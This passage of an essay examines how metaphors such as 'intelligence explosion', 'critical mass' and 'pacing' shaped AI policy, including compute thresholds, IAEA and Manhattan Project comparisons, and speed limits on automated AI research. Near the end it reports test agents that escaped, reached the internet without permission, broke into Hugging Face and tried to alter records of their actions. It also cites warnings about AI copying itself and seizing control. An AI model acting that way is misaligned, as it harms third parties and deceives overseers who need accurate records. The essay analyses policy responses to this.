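Chinese policy documents offer a partial comparison, because Chinese has its own stock of images. The State Council's 2017 national AI plan described advances in the field as setting off "chain breakthroughs", a phrase that in Chinese begins with the same two characters as the term for a nuclear chain reaction. Like OpenAI's "avalanche", the phrase suggests many discoveries to come, and the plan uses it to argue for investment.

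In 2018 President Xi Jinping spoke of AI's "lead goose" effect, meaning that AI pulls other technologies along as the first goose leads a flock. Like "takeoff", this is a flight metaphor, but it describes what follows AI and doesn't imply a moment of departure.

Chinese officials have described the dangers more plainly. In a 2024 safety framework, a national standards committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The AI Act's list also includes models that copy themselves and problems of human control. This overlap is weak evidence against the theory that English metaphors produced these fears. Officials who used different images gave similar warnings, but not independently, because Chinese researchers read the English-language literature on AI safety and take part in the same international meetings.

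## Have the metaphors changed what governments try to regulate?

Some AI rules and proposals look like what someone worried about an intelligence explosion would ask for. Governments have imposed extra duties on developers of models that take very large amounts of computation to train, and American lawmakers have proposed inspectors inside AI companies and limits on the speed of progress. But officials could have had other reasons for any of these.

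A metaphor probably influenced a rule if the people who shaped the rule were already using the metaphor, the rule matches something the metaphor implies, and neither the evidence at the time nor anyone's interests easily explains the rule. Few cases meet the last condition. For example, the term "cyberspace" was in use before US Cyber Command was created and suggested a place to fight, but a serious breach of military networks also preceded the command and could easily explain its creation.

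### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. American rules have mostly used 10^26, ten times as many. A company training a model on 20,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the European threshold in about two weeks and the American one in about five months.

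| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| President Biden's executive order of October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |
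| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from 2027 |

The AI Act counts operations because, according to its preamble, computation roughly indicates what a model can do. The preamble also says the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and chips improve. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission can add models that fall below it. Counting operations is also practical because a company knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use, when there is no model to test.

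These thresholds resemble Good's "critical size" but probably did not originate with it. In a nuclear weapon, the critical mass is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction, about 50 kilograms for a bare ball of highly enriched uranium. Nothing similar happens to an AI model at 10^25 operations. A model trained with slightly more computation is usually slightly better, and clever engineering can matter more than the total. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model came close to the best American models of late 2024, although it was trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold.

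The thresholds also probably didn't come from the idea of a critical mass, because they vary by place and by type of model. California's is ten times higher than the EU's. Biden's order set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained on biological sequences than for other models, which makes sense as a precaution against engineered viruses but not as an estimate of when AI starts to improve itself.

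Compute thresholds for AI probably owe very little to the idea of a critical mass. They more closely resemble the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which since August 2023 has imposed extra duties, including an assessment of "systemic risks", on online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Legislators set that threshold to cover the largest companies and exempt the rest, not to mark a point where a platform changes in kind, and they seem to have had the same aim for AI.

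Compute thresholds are also a poor way to detect an intelligence explosion, because a model could speed up AI research through better software without a larger training run. Narayanan thinks regulating closed research loops, in which AI improves AI without people, is more important and more practical than regulating computation.

### Inspectors, bombs and the Manhattan Project

Nuclear comparisons have had a more visible role. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA [International Atomic Energy Agency] for superintelligence efforts". They suggested that such an agency should inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computation. The next month the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

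This was five months before Biden's order, so the nuclear comparison may have helped make compute thresholds familiar. But the order only required companies to report to their own government, with no international inspectors. The UN did not follow the nuclear model either. Its advisory body on AI declined to recommend an agency in 2024, and in 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular meeting of governments. This is closer to how the UN handles climate science than to the IAEA.

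Others took the opposite lesson from nuclear history. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US try to reach human-level AI before China through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission connects government laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to make discoveries. The comparison conveyed how much the government cared, but the programme has little else in common with a secret project to build a weapon.

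Deterrence is a third nuclear model. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a Manhattan Project for AI would alarm rivals and invite sabotage. They thought the threat of sabotage could restrain every country, much as the threat of retaliation restrains nuclear powers.

People have therefore used the same comparison to argue for international inspection, a national crash programme and mutual threats, so it can't by itself explain why a government chose any of them. A government will draw on the part of nuclear history that fits its aim, such as the first atomic bombs in 1945 if it wants to win a race, or the founding of the IAEA in 1957 if it wants to prevent one.

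Some AI researchers consider the comparison to nuclear weapons harmful. Nerlich's *Hunting for AI metaphors* quotes Stella Biderman, who leads the AI research group EleutherAI, as writing that it "heavily misleads policy-makers". Biderman expected rules inspired by the comparison to protect technology companies from competition without stopping anyone from building powerful AI.

She has a good point about control. A country needs large, unusual plants to enrich uranium, and inspectors can weigh what comes out. Advanced chips also come from very few factories, so that part of the comparison holds. But the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. Her prediction about competition has not come true for the compute thresholds, which mostly exempt small developers. The prediction would be a stronger objection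 to a licensing agency, since a large company can more easily afford the lawyers.

Some nuclear comparisons involve power plants rather than bombs. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could work permanently inside AI companies, and cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They also cite the government office that supervises large banks. If a bank regulator is an equally good model, the proposal doesn't depend on AI being like a reactor.

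### Speed limits

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

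"Pace" comes from walking and running. Runners pace themselves so that they can finish, so the word makes slowing down sound like a sensible part of reaching a goal. In AI policy it has several meanings. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean controlling when companies build AI above a given level of capability. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses it to mean improving AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. A third version, from the think tank Institute for Progress, would move staff and chips away from the riskiest research but still allow much faster progress than today's. The vagueness probably made it easier for rival companies to support the letter, but officials have to work out which policy to prepare.

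AI companies could in principle slow down without a law. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used a metaphor from mathematics to explain why they might not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If AI companies really faced this dilemma, and only once, appeals to their conscience would fail and only an outside authority could help.

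A more detailed model is less bleak. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Columbia University that Clark describes in *Import AI 468*, models two rival companies whose work raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' income. If neither company trusts the other to be rational, both race until the disaster happens. If trust is high, they almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and better monitoring can make things worse because each company would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. The case for government help with verification is therefore good, but it depends on how much the companies trust each other, which the "prisoner's dilemma" metaphor leaves out.

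Amodei published a more specific plan in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He began by arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejected a metaphor from probability in which building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses the five principles Amodei proposed for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit, and pacing. The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

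Such a wait could keep AI capability from growing to infinity by a definite date, as it would in a mathematical model of runaway growth. Suppose capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. If no doubling could take less than 3 months, only four would fit, and capability would reach 16 times its starting level. It would then keep growing sixteenfold every year, which is still extremely fast. The wait would work somewhat like the late neutrons in a reactor, which leave operators time to react.

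This calculation assumes that each new model is at most twice as capable as the last. A company that had to wait might make a bigger improvement each time. Chan and colleagues suggest preventing this by limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. That would be harder to check than a 90-day wait, because regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

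Congress has considered something similar. According to Transformer's December 2026 review of the main proposals, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Its two main rivals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December.

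The limit on capability growth fits the explosion metaphor better than approval before release does, because an explosion could happen inside a company before it released anything. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, about as long as the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues think could follow full automation. Someone who expected an explosion soon would probably not choose that delay, so the draft looks more like ordinary regulation with one unusual power added.

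Opponents attribute these proposals to the companies' self-interest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic. A speed limit that applied to every company could help those already ahead, because rivals would have fewer chances to overtake them.

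A leaked draft bill gives the charge some support. Anthropic had been circulating the bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. If Hashim is right, Anthropic's legislative work was milder than its warnings.

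But Anthropic has also accepted some disadvantages. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei had disclosed a delay in the company's training. Anthropic would also be among the first companies held back by a speed limit, because its models already do much of its research. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) sensibly argued that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become cover for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

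Amodei's stated reason for slowing down, which he gave in September, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Evidence of that acceleration and the companies' interests explain most of the plan. The idea of self-improvement explains one detail of the speed limit, that the wait applies before a model helps build its successor rather than before the company starts selling it.

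### Rules for automated AI research

Chan and colleagues used the same idea throughout a paper they published on 28 September 2026 through a Cambridge University programme on AI science and policy. The paper attracted attention because its authors included senior scientists at competing companies and people who helped create modern AI, though they wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They warned that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close".

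The explosion metaphor's best-known implication is that nobody can steer an explosion after ignition. Chan and colleagues give a separate reason for this conclusion. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish, so if years of AI progress took only months, governments would have to start preparing before the acceleration began. They also note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

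Even if the warning is right, governments might still be able to stop an explosion after it had started. Chan and colleagues also want them to monitor important AI research experiments and build the option to shut them down, which would be pointless if the process could not be stopped. They argue that the off switch has to exist beforehand, as it does in a reactor. "The window for action may close" is easier to remember than this argument, and a reader who saw only that sentence might conclude that late action is useless.

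Chan and colleagues' proposals would change what governments regulate. Product law usually applies when a company sells something, but AI companies use their best research systems internally first. They found that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies should measure. They suggest that governments consider requiring outside evaluations of some systems before a company uses them internally, and requiring some tests to be run on computers with no internet connection. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite.

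The clearest trace of the explosion idea in any of these plans is a proposed requirement that companies report how they divide their research spending. Outsiders need these figures to estimate r, the return on research effort, but a regulator worried about faulty products or hacking would hardly need them. The influence here comes from Good's argument about feedback, and the proposal would make just as much sense if he had never used the word "explosion".

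In August, the Institute for Progress published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which examined the three claims behind the employees' letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that the option to slow down is a good response. The paper found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but less evidence about how much automation would accelerate AI or how dangerous that would be. At the time, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up.

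The Institute for Progress therefore looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be small. It also wanted them to target serious, irreversible harms, be hard for officials to misuse, and avoid delaying the use of existing AI or penalising cautious companies and countries. Its 23 proposals include a budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, protection for whistleblowers, and a data centre built to show that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing.

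The institute turned "pacing" into a conditional rule. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research or into useful applications. Unlike a compute threshold, this trigger would depend on what the AI was doing. The institute also hoped optimists and pessimists could agree on the rule, since an optimist who expects no company to reach the threshold loses little by accepting it.

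Two of the 23 proposals would make sure that the United States has enough electricity and can build enough data centres for AI. They fit poorly with the image of AI research as an explosion, which more power and computing would fuel. The institute reasons that a longer American lead would give the country more time to manage the risks, which treats AI development as a race. When Clark recommended the proposals, he compared the world to the driver of a car with an accelerator but no brake, and few instruments to show its speed or the state of the engine. Earlier writers on the intelligence explosion also used driving terms to describe the remedy.

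### Does the explosion crowd out other risks?

Smith argued in November that an intelligence explosion may be "the wrong frame" for discussing AI safety.

In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), Smith called the danger of people using AI to create deadly diseases the most pressing issue facing humanity. Natural viruses kill by accident as they spread, but a person could design one to kill, and Smith thought the recent wave of cyberattacks showed that plenty of people would be willing to try. This danger doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. A law that covered only automated AI research would not apply to a model that can help someone make a pathogen but never improves itself.

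Others object that the frame draws attention away from politics. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote in September that over the next six months AI would not "launch", but the United States would hold congressional elections. Bryson (2026), in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)*, listed inequality, climate change and war among the crises already under way. She also suggested that people could, if they liked, date superintelligence from the invention of writing, as the human population has grown ever faster since then. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, called recursive self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" for discussing science-fiction scenarios without engaging with the technical questions. This criticism applies to some writing on the subject, but not to a paper that estimates r and lists the evidence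 against its own conclusion.

It is hard to tell whether the explosion metaphor crowds out other risks. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about present harms among people who read about extinction. But people can worry about several risks at once, and officials have limited time, so a committee that spends a day on self-improving AI can't spend that day on laboratory security.

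The policy documents give some reason to doubt that the crowding is severe. The Institute for Progress's 23 proposals include investment in biosecurity and cybersecurity. Chan and colleagues recommend funding better medical countermeasures against biological threats that AI makes possible. Biden's 2023 order set a lower trigger for biological models, which shows that his administration took the risk seriously. A fairer test would compare budgets and hearings before and after "intelligence explosion" became a common phrase in Washington. If spending on biosecurity fell while the danger grew, and officials gave self-improving AI as the reason, Smith would have strong evidence.

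### Words, measurements and incidents

People who support the new proposals can reply that events persuaded them. Good's phrase had been in print since 1965 without leading to any laws, so it can't by itself explain why calls for controls multiplied in 2026. Several other changes that year could explain the increase.

Axios' account of the growing support for a slowdown begins on 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly twenty years. The Trump administration, which had shown little interest in restricting AI, became the industry's gatekeeper. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a global mechanism to pause AI development and disclosed that its models were writing more than 80 percent of its code.

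On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity exercises. The agents instead communicated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The employees published their letter a week later. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called such behaviour "a warning shot" and supported coordinated efforts to slow the most advanced AI.

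This order of events mostly fits the reply. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast came out in November, after the letter, Amodei's first essay and the Cambridge paper, so it can't have prompted any of them. Until then, people outside the companies had to rely mostly on the companies' own figures. The escape of OpenAI's agents also can't explain Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, which came almost seven weeks earlier.

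The remedies people propose after an incident also depend on what they already believe. OpenAI first cancelled the stolen passwords, repaired the flaw and informed the software's maker, as any company would after a break-in. Those steps make sense whether or not AI can improve itself. Asking for automated AI research to slow down makes sense only if one also believes that the next generation of agents will arrive sooner and be harder to contain. Many of the letter's signers had probably believed this for years, much as reporters in 1979 already had several anti-nuclear stories that the accident at Three Mile Island could fit.
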